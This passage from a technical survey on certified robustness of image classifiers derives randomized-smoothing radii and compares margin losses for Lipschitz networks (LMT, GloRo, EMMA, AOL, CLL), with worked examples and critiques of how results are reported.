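This ratio grows with the component of z along δ. To win a share p of the votes at x but lose as many as possible at x + δ, a classifier must return A where that component is small and another class where it is large. The worst case is therefore a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Along δ the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian, so the boundary lies at distance σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The attacker moves the image towards the boundary by ‖δ‖, and the share of A becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).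 Class A keeps its majority as long as

‖δ‖ < R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

If class A gets a share p = 0.9 of the votes under noise with σ = 0.5, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p) = 0.64. At a distance of 0.3 from the original input, class A still gets at least Φ(1.28 − 0.3/0.5), or 75%, of the votes.

Cohen and colleagues proved that this is the largest radius that can be certified from p alone. A real network's decision boundary is rarely the worst case, so its true robust radius can be larger.

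If the runner-up class has share p_B, the radius is (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Replacing p_B with its upper limit, 1 − p_A, gives the simpler formula, σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that the simpler formula certifies nothing when p_A is at most 1/2, though the longer formula can still give a positive radius, such as 0.58σ when p_A is 45% and p_B is 10%.

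### A Lipschitz bound after a change of scale

Each class's share is converted into a score, s_c(x) = Φ⁻¹( P( f(x + η) = c ) ). By the argument above, a score can fall by at most ‖δ‖/σ, so every score is Lipschitz with constant L = 1/σ. Because each score has its own bound, the difference s_A − s_B falls by at most 2‖δ‖/σ, and stays positive while ‖δ‖ is below σ·(s_A − s_B)/2. This radius is again the margin divided by 2L, as for Lipschitz networks in ℓ∞.

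Applying Φ⁻¹ to the raw share p gives a larger certified radius than using p directly. The raw share is also Lipschitz, with constant 0.4/σ, but this constant is the steepest slope, which occurs at p = 1/2. Using it for every p would certify a radius of only 0.50 in the example above. Φ⁻¹ accounts for the fact that p must change more slowly when it is close to 1.

### Cohen and colleagues' algorithm

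Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the algorithm estimates it by sampling.

1. Draw 100 noisy copies of the image, run f on each, and select the most frequent class.
2. Draw 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often f returns that class.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on p that is too high with probability at most α = 0.001.
4. If the bound exceeds 1/2, return the class and the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

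The separate selection samples matter because reusing them to estimate the selected class's vote share would overstate that share if the class had done well by chance. If the selected class gets 90,000 of the 100,000 votes at σ = 0.5, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius about 0.63. With 900 of 1,000 votes, the radius is only about 0.55.

Sampling also limits the certified radius. If all n votes agree, the lower bound on the top class's probability is α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ, even for a classifier that returns the same class everywhere. Increasing n from 10,000 to a million raises the maximum radius only from 3.2σ to about 4.3σ. A certificate at a large radius therefore needs a large σ, which destroys more of the image.

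The base classifier has to recognise noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on images with Gaussian noise added. Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card. Prediction alone took only 0.15 seconds for 100 votes on ImageNet, but at σ = 0.25 it abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 votes, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can force abstentions at distances slightly inside the certified radius by bringing the vote close to even.

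### How reporting conventions can flatter a result

At 110 seconds per image, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about 64 days on one GPU, so papers usually certify a subset of about 500. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used only 250. A random subset gives an unbiased estimate of certified accuracy, but choosing settings on that same subset inflates the accuracy reported for the best setting, especially when the subset is small.

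Most papers train or test at several noise levels σ and report the accuracy for the best σ at each radius. The table shows the effect on Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, as listed in *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020). All figures are percentages.

| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
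| σ = 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 |
| Best σ at each radius | 67 | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |

No single classifier achieves the last row. Anyone who wants certificates at radius 2 must use σ = 1.00 and accept 38% at radius 0.5 instead of the row's 49%. The convention is fair to a user who fixes the radius first, but it misleads a reader who mistakes the row for one classifier's curve. Trying more noise levels can only raise the row's figures. The convention also led to an error in Cohen and colleagues' summary, which credits the 19% at radius 2.0 to σ = 0.50, a noise level that cannot certify beyond 1.91.

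The number of samples also varies, usually between 10,000 and 100,000. Using fewer samples lowers certified accuracy. There is no standard correction for this because the drop at a given radius depends on the model and the dataset, as *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out.

### MACER and the average certified radius

Training on noisy images makes f accurate under noise but does not directly optimize the certified radius. MACER ("maximizing the certified radius") includes the radius in the loss, which has one term that penalizes misclassification and another that penalizes correct predictions whose radius is too small.

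The vote count changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't use it. MACER replaces it with p̂_c, the average softmax probability of class c over k noisy copies, and defines

ξ = Φ⁻¹(p̂_y) − Φ⁻¹( max_{i≠y} p̂_i ).

The estimated radius is then σξ/2, and the loss is

L_MACER = −log p̂_y + (λσ/2)·max(γ − ξ, 0),

where the second term applies only if p̂_y is the largest average. That term is a hinge: it falls in a straight line as the radius grows and is zero once ξ reaches γ. This makes MACER a margin loss whose margin is a distance in the image space. The cut-off also keeps training stable, because the slope of Φ⁻¹ is 2.5 at p = 0.5 but nearly 300 at p = 0.999. Zhai and colleagues set γ = 8, which corresponds to a radius of 4σ, so the loss keeps pushing until just past the 3.8σ that 100,000 samples can certify. The weight λ trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy at large radii.

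Curves of certified accuracy against radius often cross, so Zhai and colleagues also ranked methods by average certified radius (ACR), the mean radius over the test set with misclassified images counted as zero. ACR equals the area under the curve. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, their method, MACER, had an ACR of 0.556, compared with 0.416 for plain noise training and 0.538 for SmoothAdv, which trains on attacks against the smoothed classifier. MACER's certified accuracy was higher than SmoothAdv's at radius 0.5 (59% vs. 57%) but lower at 0.75 (43% vs. 47%). MACER needs no attacks in training, and on ImageNet it trained in 118 hours, compared with 193 for SmoothAdv.

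### The case against the average

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using ACR. One objection is that a classifier that always returns the same class can have a high ACR. Its votes are unanimous, so only the number of samples limits its radius, and its ACR grows without bound as that number rises. They compare it with a classifier that gives the right class 90% of the votes on every image, using two equally common classes and σ = 1. With 100 samples, the constant classifier has the lower ACR, 0.750 against 0.756. With 200 it has the higher one, 0.913 against 0.909, and at the standard 100,000 the formula gives it 1.91 against 1.26.

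The average also gives much more weight to improvements on easy images than on hard ones. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.76σ to an image's radius. A hard image gains nothing when its p rises from 0 to 0.49, and p would then have to reach almost 0.78 to add the same 0.76σ.

Sun and colleagues then checked whether this incentive had shaped training methods. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5, with certified accuracy in per cent. CAT-RS is a 2023 method that treats easy and hard images differently. The last row shows results for Sun and colleagues' method, which deliberately focuses on easy images. It drops hard images early in training, shows easy ones more often, and searches for noise that fools the network on the easy ones.

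| Training method | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise | 0.562 | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| MACER | 0.680 | 64.7 | 49.5 | 34.0 | 19.2 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3 | 49.9 | 33.7 | 19.5 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 |
| Easy images only | 0.760 | 59.3 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |

The method that ignores hard images had the highest ACR and the lowest accuracy at radius 0. It also had the highest ACR at the other two noise levels on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet it achieved 85% to 97% of the best method's gain over plain noise training. These tests also did not reproduce MACER's lead over SmoothAdv, as MACER trailed at all three noise levels.

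Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 conference papers from 2020 to 2024 and found ten that customised the model and claimed the best results. Seven of the ten based that claim on average certified radius (ACR) alone, without better certified accuracy at every radius. Sun and colleagues suggest replacing ACR with the best certified accuracy at each radius when the sampling settings are fixed, and with the full distribution of p when they vary.

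The argument against ranking methods by ACR is convincing, but the newer losses still have value. At radius 1.0, CAT-RS certifies 38.5% of images, compared with 23.7% for plain noise, which is a gain for anyone who needs that radius. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made this kind of progress. Papers continue to report ACR, though no published defence of it seems to have appeared.

### Denoised smoothing

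The certificate assumes nothing about f, so f may contain a denoiser. Denoised smoothing adds noise to the image, removes as much of it as possible, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) uses a diffusion model as the denoiser. This is an image generator that learns to remove noise of many strengths. At step t of its schedule, the model is trained on images multiplied by √α_t plus noise of variance 1 − α_t. The method finds the step at which (1 − α_t)/α_t equals σ², multiplies the noisy image by √α_t, and denoises it once. Diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, which doubles every distance, so σ = 0.25 on the usual scale of 0 to 1 becomes 0.5 and requires α_t = 0.8.

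A single denoising step leaves the image blurry but mostly faithful to the original. The usual process of many small random steps gives sharper images but adds details that the original lacked, sometimes those of another class.

The denoising method certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 with no new training, compared with 57% for the best earlier method. Part of the gain comes from the classifier's training data, which went beyond ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 at the same radius, the method certified 63.0% of images with a classifier trained on extra data and 55.7% with one trained only on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning the second classifier on denoised images raised its certified accuracy to 63.8%.

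In diffusion-denoised smoothing, the denoiser misestimates the noise, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by fine-tuning the classifier on the hardest cases, using a gradient step to find noise that raises the classifier's loss after denoising. The paper's ImageNet figures appear to be the highest of 2025 and 2026. All figures in the table are percentages at the best σ.

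| Method | Test images | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result, no diffusion model | varies | 57.0 | 44.6 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 1,000 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| The same method, fine-tuned by Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 68 | 59 | 49 | 39 | 22 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

With 100 images, the standard error of the 74% is about 4.4 points, so it is not clearly better than 71.1%. The gain over ordinary fine-tuning at radius 0.5 is six images. The new method's lead at every radius is more persuasive, though at radius 2.0 it leads by only one image.

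Each certificate in the last three rows takes 10,000 passes through a 552-million-parameter denoiser and then a classifier. Methods that denoise in many steps take even more computation. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, timed one such method, DensePure, at up to 52 minutes per ImageNet image. They trained a single network to denoise and classify in one pass. This network beat Carlini and colleagues' certified accuracy by an average of 5.3 percentage points across the radii, with about one eighty-fifth of the computation.

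Other work reduces the amount of sampling. *RRISE* (2026) describes methods that stop sampling once the radius estimate is stable or use fewer samples on easy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the effect of the noise with a locally linear approximation of the network, which makes certification nearly ten times faster.

### Comparison with deterministic certificates

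Smoothing has much higher reported certified accuracy on ImageNet than LipNeXt or LiResNet. At radius 1, Carlini and colleagues certify 54.3% of images with smoothing, while LipNeXt certifies 22.4%. At radius 36/255 (about 0.14), *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports 56.1% for a smoothed ResNet using 2,000 passes per image and 35.0% for LiResNet using one.

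These gaps reflect more than the difference between the two approaches. Carlini and colleagues tested 1,000 images with a classifier that had extra training data, whereas LipNeXt was trained only on ImageNet. Also, a Lipschitz certificate applies to the network that makes the prediction, while a smoothing certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, whose output a user can only estimate by voting. Avoiding an abstention may take thousands of votes.

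Smoothing's guarantee is also probabilistic, even without floating-point errors. At α = 0.001, up to 50 of 50,000 certificates could be wrong on average. Hu and colleagues, who built LipNeXt, consider this unacceptable where security requires an absolute guarantee. They add that a lower error rate would need many more samples, but for a unanimous vote the bound is α^(1/n), so doubling the samples lowers the error rate to one in a million at the same radius. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy barely depends on α. The computation needed per image is a more serious obstacle, which Brau and colleagues also count against smoothing.

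Zargarbashi and colleagues reduce the computation needed by weakening the guarantee. They replace the sampling step with a faster test calibrated on unlabelled images. The test needs one pass, plus 50 to choose the label, and approves 56% of images, while full smoothing certifies 70%. The guarantee holds only on average over future images: the chance that the test approves a prediction an attacker has changed is at most 5%. Certified accuracy under this rule is therefore a third kind of figure and can't be compared with the other two.

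## How margin losses are built, from the hinge to calibrated cross-entropy

A known Lipschitz constant gives every correctly classified image a certified radius, but that radius may be small. Brau and colleagues stress that training has to move the decision boundary away from the images. Margin losses are the usual tool for this.

Write K_yi for the Lipschitz constant of the difference z_y − z_i between the true class's logit and a rival's. In ℓ2, a network with constant L has K_yi of at most √2·L. No change shorter than

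r_i = (z_y − z_i) / K_yi

can make class i overtake class y, so the smallest r_i is the certified radius. With only two classes the subscripts can go, leaving r = M/K, where M is the margin. A negative r means that the network has misclassified the image.

### Why plain cross-entropy stops enlarging margins

With two classes and margin M, cross-entropy equals log(1 + exp(−M)). The size of its slope with respect to M is 1/(1 + exp(M)), which is 0.5 at M = 0, about 0.007 at M = 5 and about 0.00005 at M = 10. Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021) conclude in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* that once the loss is small, its gradient no longer enlarges the margin, even if the network could learn a larger one.

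Since M = K·r, an ordinary network can also reach a small loss by raising K while r stays where it is.

Fixing K prevents this but causes a different problem. Suppose two images with different labels lie a distance d apart, and a 1-Lipschitz network gives them margins M₁ and M₂. The difference between the two classes' logits must change by at least M₁ + M₂ from one image to the other, but it can change by at most √2·d, so the spacing of the data limits the margins. At a margin of 0.34, typical of the small values in such networks, the two-class loss is still 0.54. Its slope there is 0.42, compared with 0.58 at a margin of −0.34, so cross-entropy at this scale hardly distinguishes a safe image from a misclassified one.

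*Pay attention to your loss* (2021) shows that a 1-Lipschitz network can't reach zero binary cross-entropy, though some network attains the minimum loss. It attributes part of these networks' poor accuracy to the loss's implicit scale of 1 rather than to a lack of suitable 1-Lipschitz functions. Multiplying the scores by a larger factor before computing the loss helps up to a point, but can then cause overfitting. An ordinary network behaves roughly like a 1-Lipschitz one trained with an infinite factor.

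A margin loss therefore needs a target radius and a scale suited to the size of the logits.

### The hinge

The hinge loss comes from support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. With labels y = ±1 and a single score f(x), it is

max(1 − y·f(x), 0) + λ‖f‖².

For a linear classifier, ‖f‖ is the length of the weight vector, which is also its Lipschitz constant. A sample with y·f(x) ≥ 1 lies at least 1/‖f‖ from the boundary, so shrinking ‖f‖ widens the margin. Without the penalty on ‖f‖, the classifier could satisfy the condition by scaling up its scores.

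Losch and colleagues describe a version of the hinge loss for Lipschitz networks, max(Kε − y·f(x), 0), where K is the Lipschitz constant and ε is the target radius. This equals K·max(ε − r, 0), where r is the sample's certified radius, so the loss is zero once r reaches ε. A network that outputs zero everywhere is a trivial solution, since it has K = 0 and no loss, so the hinge works best with K held fixed. Even then, the slope is the same for every sample inside the margin, however badly the network misclassifies it, and zero for samples outside, so training provides no extra margin for test images that fall a little closer to the boundary.

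### Putting the Lipschitz constant into cross-entropy

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, kept cross-entropy and made the comparison between classes harder. Their method, LMT, adds √2·c·L to every logit except the true one, where c is the radius the user requires:

L_LMT = −log( exp(z_y) / ( exp(z_y) + Σ_{i≠y} exp(z_i + √2·c·L) ) ).

The true class still has the highest score after this addition only if the certified radius exceeds c. At each training step, one round of power iteration per layer updates the estimate of L, which takes about as much computation as one extra image in the batch. The gradient also flows through L, so training lowers L as well as raising the margins.

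Tsuzuku and colleagues had reason to train the bound itself, because most of its looseness seemed to come from multiplying the layer norms. On an ordinarily trained network, they estimated that this product was about 40 times the true global Lipschitz constant, while the global constant was only 1.13 times the local one around each image. The factor of 40 is rough because they estimated the true constants from the largest gradients they could find, which may be too low.

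The two-class form of LMT's loss, log(1 + exp(−K(r − c))) with K = √2·L, shows its weakness. Raising K lowers the loss when r is greater than c, but increases it when r is less than c. When c is too large for most of the training images, the optimiser can therefore reduce the average loss by flattening the whole function. Tsuzuku and colleagues acknowledge that constant functions become optimal when c is extremely large.

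GloRo, from Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, adds a class, written ⊥, that means "not certified". If j is the predicted class, the new logit is

z_⊥ = max_{i≠j} ( z_i + ε·K_ji ).

This is the highest value that any other class could reach, relative to class j, within the ball. If z_j exceeds it, the prediction is robust. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy over the original classes plus ⊥, which is never the correct label.

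Suppose an image has logits 3, 1 and 0, the first class is true, and ε = 0.5. If every pairwise constant is 2, then z_⊥ = 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The image is certified and its loss is 0.44, compared with 0.17 for plain cross-entropy. In a steeper network with the same logits but constants of 5, z_⊥ is 3.5, so the network outputs ⊥ and the loss rises to 1.04.

Leino and colleagues prove that if one classifier can be certified at a finite set of points using local Lipschitz constants, another classifier exists that labels those points identically and can be certified at them using its global constant. They construct the second classifier by making its score grow steadily with distance from the decision boundary, but they note that training may not find such a network.

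GloRo also has a variant modelled on TRADES, an adversarial-training method that weights correctness and robustness separately. The variant's loss is the clean cross-entropy plus a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs with and without ⊥. TRADES estimates its robustness term with attacks, which may miss errors, whereas GloRo's term can only overstate them.

GloRo's extra logit depends on a single rival class at each step. Hu and colleagues, who designed LiResNet, call this "whack-a-mole" because when training pushes one rival down, another becomes the closest. Over the first 100 epochs on TinyImageNet, the closest rival changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of images. On CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes instead of 200, it changed for only about 10%.

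Their replacement, EMMA (efficient margin maximization), raises every rival's logit by its own amount:

L_EMMA = −log( exp(z_y) / Σ_i exp(z_i + ε_i·K_yi) ), where ε_i is r_i limited to the range from 0 to ε, and ε_y = 0.

EMMA holds each ε_i constant when computing the gradient but still differentiates through K_yi. In the example with constants of 5, the rivals' radii are 0.4 and 0.6, so EMMA uses 0.4 for the first and caps the second at 0.5. The adjusted logits are then 3 for the true class and 3 and 2.5 for the rivals. The slope of the loss with respect to the weaker rival's logit is 0.23, compared with 0.02 under GloRo, because GloRo's ⊥ term acts only on the stronger rival.

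EMMA is closer to LMT than to GloRo, but it never sets a target beyond the radius that the network currently achieves. Inside the margin, the rival's adjusted score equals the true class's score. With two classes, the loss then stays at log 2 and the slope at 0.5 for every r between 0 and ε, so EMMA acts there much like a hinge. The loss does not fall as an image moves from the boundary towards the target, so its value is a poor guide to progress. EMMA also leaves K free, as LMT and GloRo do.

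### Losses for networks with a fixed constant

In a 1-Lipschitz network the optimiser can't change K, which allows simpler losses. Singla and colleagues subtract a multiple of the certified radius from cross-entropy:

L_CR = cross-entropy − γ·max(M/√2, 0).

Certificate regularisation cuts its term off at zero because, without the cut-off, misclassified images dominated the term and the radii of correctly classified images stayed small.

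Lai and colleagues, who built BRONet, object that the cut-off makes the gradient jump, that images with large margins come to dominate training, and that the network tends to give up clean accuracy for margin. With two classes and γ = 0.5, the total slope is 0.50 just on the wrong side of the boundary and 0.85 just on the right side. At a margin of 1.5 it is still 0.54, so an image that is already safe has more influence than one the network narrowly misclassifies. They also say that the term's gradient tends to infinity for confident predictions, but this is the gradient with respect to the predicted probability. The gradient with respect to the logits, which is what reaches the network, is constant, and the problem is that it doesn't shrink as the margin grows.

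The AOL loss sets a definite target instead. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, subtract an offset u from the true class's logit, divide all the logits by a temperature t, and multiply the resulting loss by t:

L_AOL = t · cross-entropy( softmax( (z − u·e_y)/t ) ),

where e_y has a 1 for the true class and zeros elsewhere. They use u = √2, because in a 1-Lipschitz network a margin of √2 certifies a radius of 1. With t = 1/4, the slope stays close to 1 while the margin is below 1/2. With two classes it is 0.97 at M = 0.5, falls to 0.5 at M = √2, and is 0.09 at M = 2. Dividing the logits by t makes the gradient 1/t times larger, and the final multiplication cancels that, so changing t alters which images matter without altering the largest possible slope.

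Raising u and t together lowers clean accuracy and raises certified accuracy at large radii. The target radius of 1 is more than twice the largest standard CIFAR radius, 108/255, presumably to allow for smaller margins on test images than on training images. The parameters u and t have the meanings Prach and Lampert intend only while the Lipschitz constant stays at 1.

BRONet's logit annealing loss adds a factor that fades as the true class's probability p_y rises:

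L_LA = −T·(1 − p_y)^β · log p_y, with p = softmax( (z − ξ·e_y)/T ).

The defaults are T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. The factor comes from the focal loss, which reduces the weight of easy examples. With two classes, the factor is 0.71 at a margin of 0, 0.31 at 1 and 0.03 at 2, so most of the decrease happens before the image reaches the target margin of 2.

Lai and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz network has limited capacity and should not use it on images that are already safe. They support this with a theorem that the average margin loss is at least the error rate minus a term for the network's complexity. They bound the complexity by L/τ times the average length of an image vector, where τ is the margin at which the loss reaches zero. For a mid-grey CIFAR image that length is about 28, so with L = τ = 1 the theorem guarantees only a lower bound far below zero, which is uninformative because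 the loss is always between 0 and 1. The spacing argument above supports the idea better, as does their observation that no training image had a margin above 2.0, even when they raised γ in certificate regularisation.

The contribution of the annealing itself is less clear. Varying β from 1 to 7 changed certified accuracy at 36/255 by less than 0.3 points in the paper's CIFAR-100 test. The loss also has three settings to tune. BRONet's first layers are not 1-Lipschitz by construction, so its training combines logit annealing with EMMA, which controls the norms of those layers.

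### Deriving the calibrated Lipschitz-margin loss

Losch and colleagues wanted a target radius and a scale that would keep their meaning when the Lipschitz constant K changed. The binary form of their calibrated Lipschitz-margin loss (CLL) again uses labels y = ±1 and a single score f(x) with constant K. Its derivation has three steps.

**Normalise.** Divide the score by K:

s = y·f(x)/K.

If s is positive, the image lies at least s from the decision boundary, measured in the input space.

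**Set the scale.** The logistic function h(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)) turns a score into a probability. Ordinary binary cross-entropy applies it to f(x) directly. CLL applies it to s/σ and chooses σ so that the probability is p at distance −ε and 1 − p at distance ε:

h(−ε/σ) = p and h(ε/σ) = 1 − p.

Apply the inverse function, h⁻¹(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), to both equations. This gives −ε/σ = h⁻¹(p) and ε/σ = h⁻¹(1 − p). Subtracting one from the other gives

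σ = 2ε / ( h⁻¹(1 − p) − h⁻¹(p) ).

**Subtract the offset.** During training, replace s by s − ε. An image exactly at the target distance now gets probability 0.5, and one on the decision boundary gets p. The full objective is the average of

L_CLL = log( 1 + exp( (ε − s)/σ ) ),

plus a small penalty λK². At test time the offset is absent.

For ε = 0.5 and p = 0.01, h⁻¹(0.99) is 4.595 and h⁻¹(0.01) is −4.595, so σ = 1/9.19 = 0.109. With p = 0.25, σ is 0.455. The table gives the true class's probability in training and the resulting loss.

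| Signed distance s | p = 0.01: probability | p = 0.01: loss | p = 0.25: probability | p = 0.25: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (misclassified) | 0.0001 | 9.19 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 0 (on the boundary) | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 (at the target) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 (twice the target) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

The target distance is the same in both cases, but the loss for an image on the boundary is 4.61 with p = 0.01 and only 1.39 with p = 0.25. Losch and colleagues call this tolerance for images inside the margin "slack", and p controls it.

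Slack also changes how much each image influences training. The slope of the loss is proportional to one minus the probability. At p = 0.01, an image at distance 1 has about a hundredth as much influence as an image on the boundary, so the loss is close to a hinge. At p = 0.25, it has a third as much. High slack therefore keeps pushing safe images outwards and allows more failures near the boundary, which tends to lower clean accuracy. Low slack suits data that the network can separate well. On their two-dimensional toy problem, Losch and colleagues could lower p to 10⁻¹². They started from 10⁻³ because training converged faster that way.

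The code apparently uses p/2 where the printed formula has p, so the probability on the boundary is half the published setting. The printed formula gives an infinite σ at p = 0.5 and a negative one above it, yet the experiments include values of p up to 0.8. Two reported values of the steepness, 1/σ, also match p/2. For ε = 0.5 and p = 0.01, the formula gives 9.2, but the paper lists 10.6, which is the result for p = 0.005. For ε = 1 and p = 0.025, it gives 3.7, but the paper lists 4.4, which is the result for p = 0.0125.

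The steepness 1/σ is also the Lipschitz constant of the scaled score f(x)/(σK), for any K. Losch and colleagues assign this constant to the whole model, including the logistic function, but the logistic function's slope never exceeds 1/4, so the strict constant is a quarter as large. In either case, the user sets the constant through ε and p.

The loss depends only on f(x)/K, so it doesn't prevent K from drifting upwards during training. The penalty λK² is added for this reason. In one CIFAR-10 network, K settled near 1,000. Results hardly changed for λ between about 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁴, and got worse outside that range. Losch and colleagues could not explain the drop at very small λ.

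### The multiclass form and the AOL loss

With more than two classes, CLL normalises each logit difference by its own constant. The softmax inputs are

g_i = ε/σ + (z_i − z_y)/(σ·K_yi) for i ≠ y, and g_y = −ε/σ.

Subtracting g_y from every input changes no probability and leaves

L_CLL = log( 1 + Σ_{i≠y} exp( (2ε − r_i)/σ ) ).

Losch and colleagues present this as a generalisation of the binary loss, but the offset has doubled. With two classes, the probability is 0.5 at a radius of 2ε, not at ε as in the binary loss, so an ε in the multiclass loss corresponds to a target radius of 2ε. Replacing ε with ε/2 in the two offset terms would make the two losses agree.

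The AOL loss follows by fixing K. In a 1-Lipschitz network, set every K_yi to √2. The exponent becomes

(2ε − (z_y − z_i)/√2)/σ = (2√2·ε − (z_y − z_i)) / (√2·σ),

which is the AOL exponent with u = 2√2·ε and t = √2·σ. The two losses then differ only by AOL's final factor t, which rescales all gradients equally. Prach and Lampert's defaults correspond to ε = 0.5 and σ = 0.177, and so to a target radius 2ε of 1, as they intended.

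The difference matters when K can change. If K_yi rose to 100 under AOL's fixed settings, the target radius u/K_yi would shrink from 1 to 0.014, while CLL's target would stay the same.

In the two-class case, four of these losses have the form log(1 + exp(−a(r − b))), though AOL also has an outer factor. The steepness a determines the slack, and b is the target radius.

| Loss | Steepness a | Target radius b | What determines the steepness |
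|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | K | 0 | The optimiser, unless K is fixed |
| LMT | K | c | The optimiser, unless K is fixed |
| AOL | K/t | u/K | The user's choice of t, with K fixed at √2 |
| CLL, multiclass | 1/σ | 2ε | The user's choice of ε and p |

Losch and colleagues multiplied GloRo's logits by various constants before computing the loss. This did not change the steepness of the trained model, and it changed the accuracy little or not at all. This form also explains that result, because GloRo leaves K free and the optimiser can cancel the constant by changing K in the opposite direction.

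### Why rescaling a trained network changes nothing

Divide all the logits of a trained network by a constant T > 0. Their order stays the same, so every prediction does too. Each margin M becomes M/T. For any two inputs x and x′,

‖F(x)/T − F(x′)/T‖ = ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖/T ≤ (L/T)·‖x − x′‖,

so the Lipschitz constant becomes L/T. The certified radius is then

(M/T) / (√2·L/T) = M/(√2·L),

exactly as before. Chiron and colleagues give this argument. It also works for the product of layer norms, because dividing the last layer's weights and biases by T divides that layer's norm by T, and for the pairwise constants K_yi.

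The scale of the logits affects training because cross-entropy depends on it. With two classes, the loss has slopes of 0.48 and 0.27 for images with margins of 0.1 and 1, so both images influence the next update. If the logits are multiplied by 20, the slopes with respect to the scaled margins become 0.12 and about two billionths. The second image then has almost no influence, and later updates move the boundary differently.

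The proof also qualifies Prach and Lampert's explanation of why dividing each layer's weights by its norm after training fails. They say it fails because it shrinks the range of the outputs. In a ReLU network without biases, however, this only divides the logits by a constant and leaves the predictions and certificates unchanged, so the problem is that the margins were already small compared with the product bound.

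Losch and colleagues argue that a small Lipschitz constant makes the decision boundary too smooth. But scaling down any network's logits can make its constant arbitrarily small without moving the boundary. A small constant restricts the boundary only when the network is trained with a loss that rewards logits of a particular size.

### Three meanings of "calibrated"

The "calibrated" in CLL means fitted to the margin. The target radius, the chosen p and the current Lipschitz constant determine the scale σ.

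In most of machine learning, "calibrated" means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, when a calibrated network makes predictions with 80% confidence, 80% of them are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose 1,000 predictions fall into two bins. The first holds 600 predictions with an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 80%, and the second holds 400 with an average confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 60%. The error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 percentage points.

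The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides the logits by whichever T gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out images. By the proof above, it can improve a network's calibration without changing any certified radius. Fitting the loss to a margin does not calibrate the probabilities, however. With the binary CLL and p = 0.01, a test image at certified distance ε gets a confidence of 99% because the user chose that value of p, regardless of how often such predictions are right. Chiron and colleagues link margin fitting to calibration with a training method, LiST, that adjusts the Lipschitz constant until the best T is 1.

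Robust error, the share of images on which a classifier is not robustly correct, changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly and uses a smoother surrogate loss. In learning theory, the surrogate is calibrated if bringing its expected value close to its minimum also brings the target error close to its own minimum. Cross-entropy is calibrated for ordinary classification error, but this doesn't imply that it is calibrated for robust error. Showing that requires separate theorems, and choosing σ to match ε does not replace them.

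## Loss comparisons on certified accuracy

The losses described above differ in steepness and in how far they are designed to push images from the decision boundary, but their formulas don't show which one certifies the most images. The usual test trains the same architecture with each loss and compares certified accuracy at several radii. The models also need roughly equal clean accuracy, because these losses can raise certified accuracy at large radii by lowering clean accuracy.

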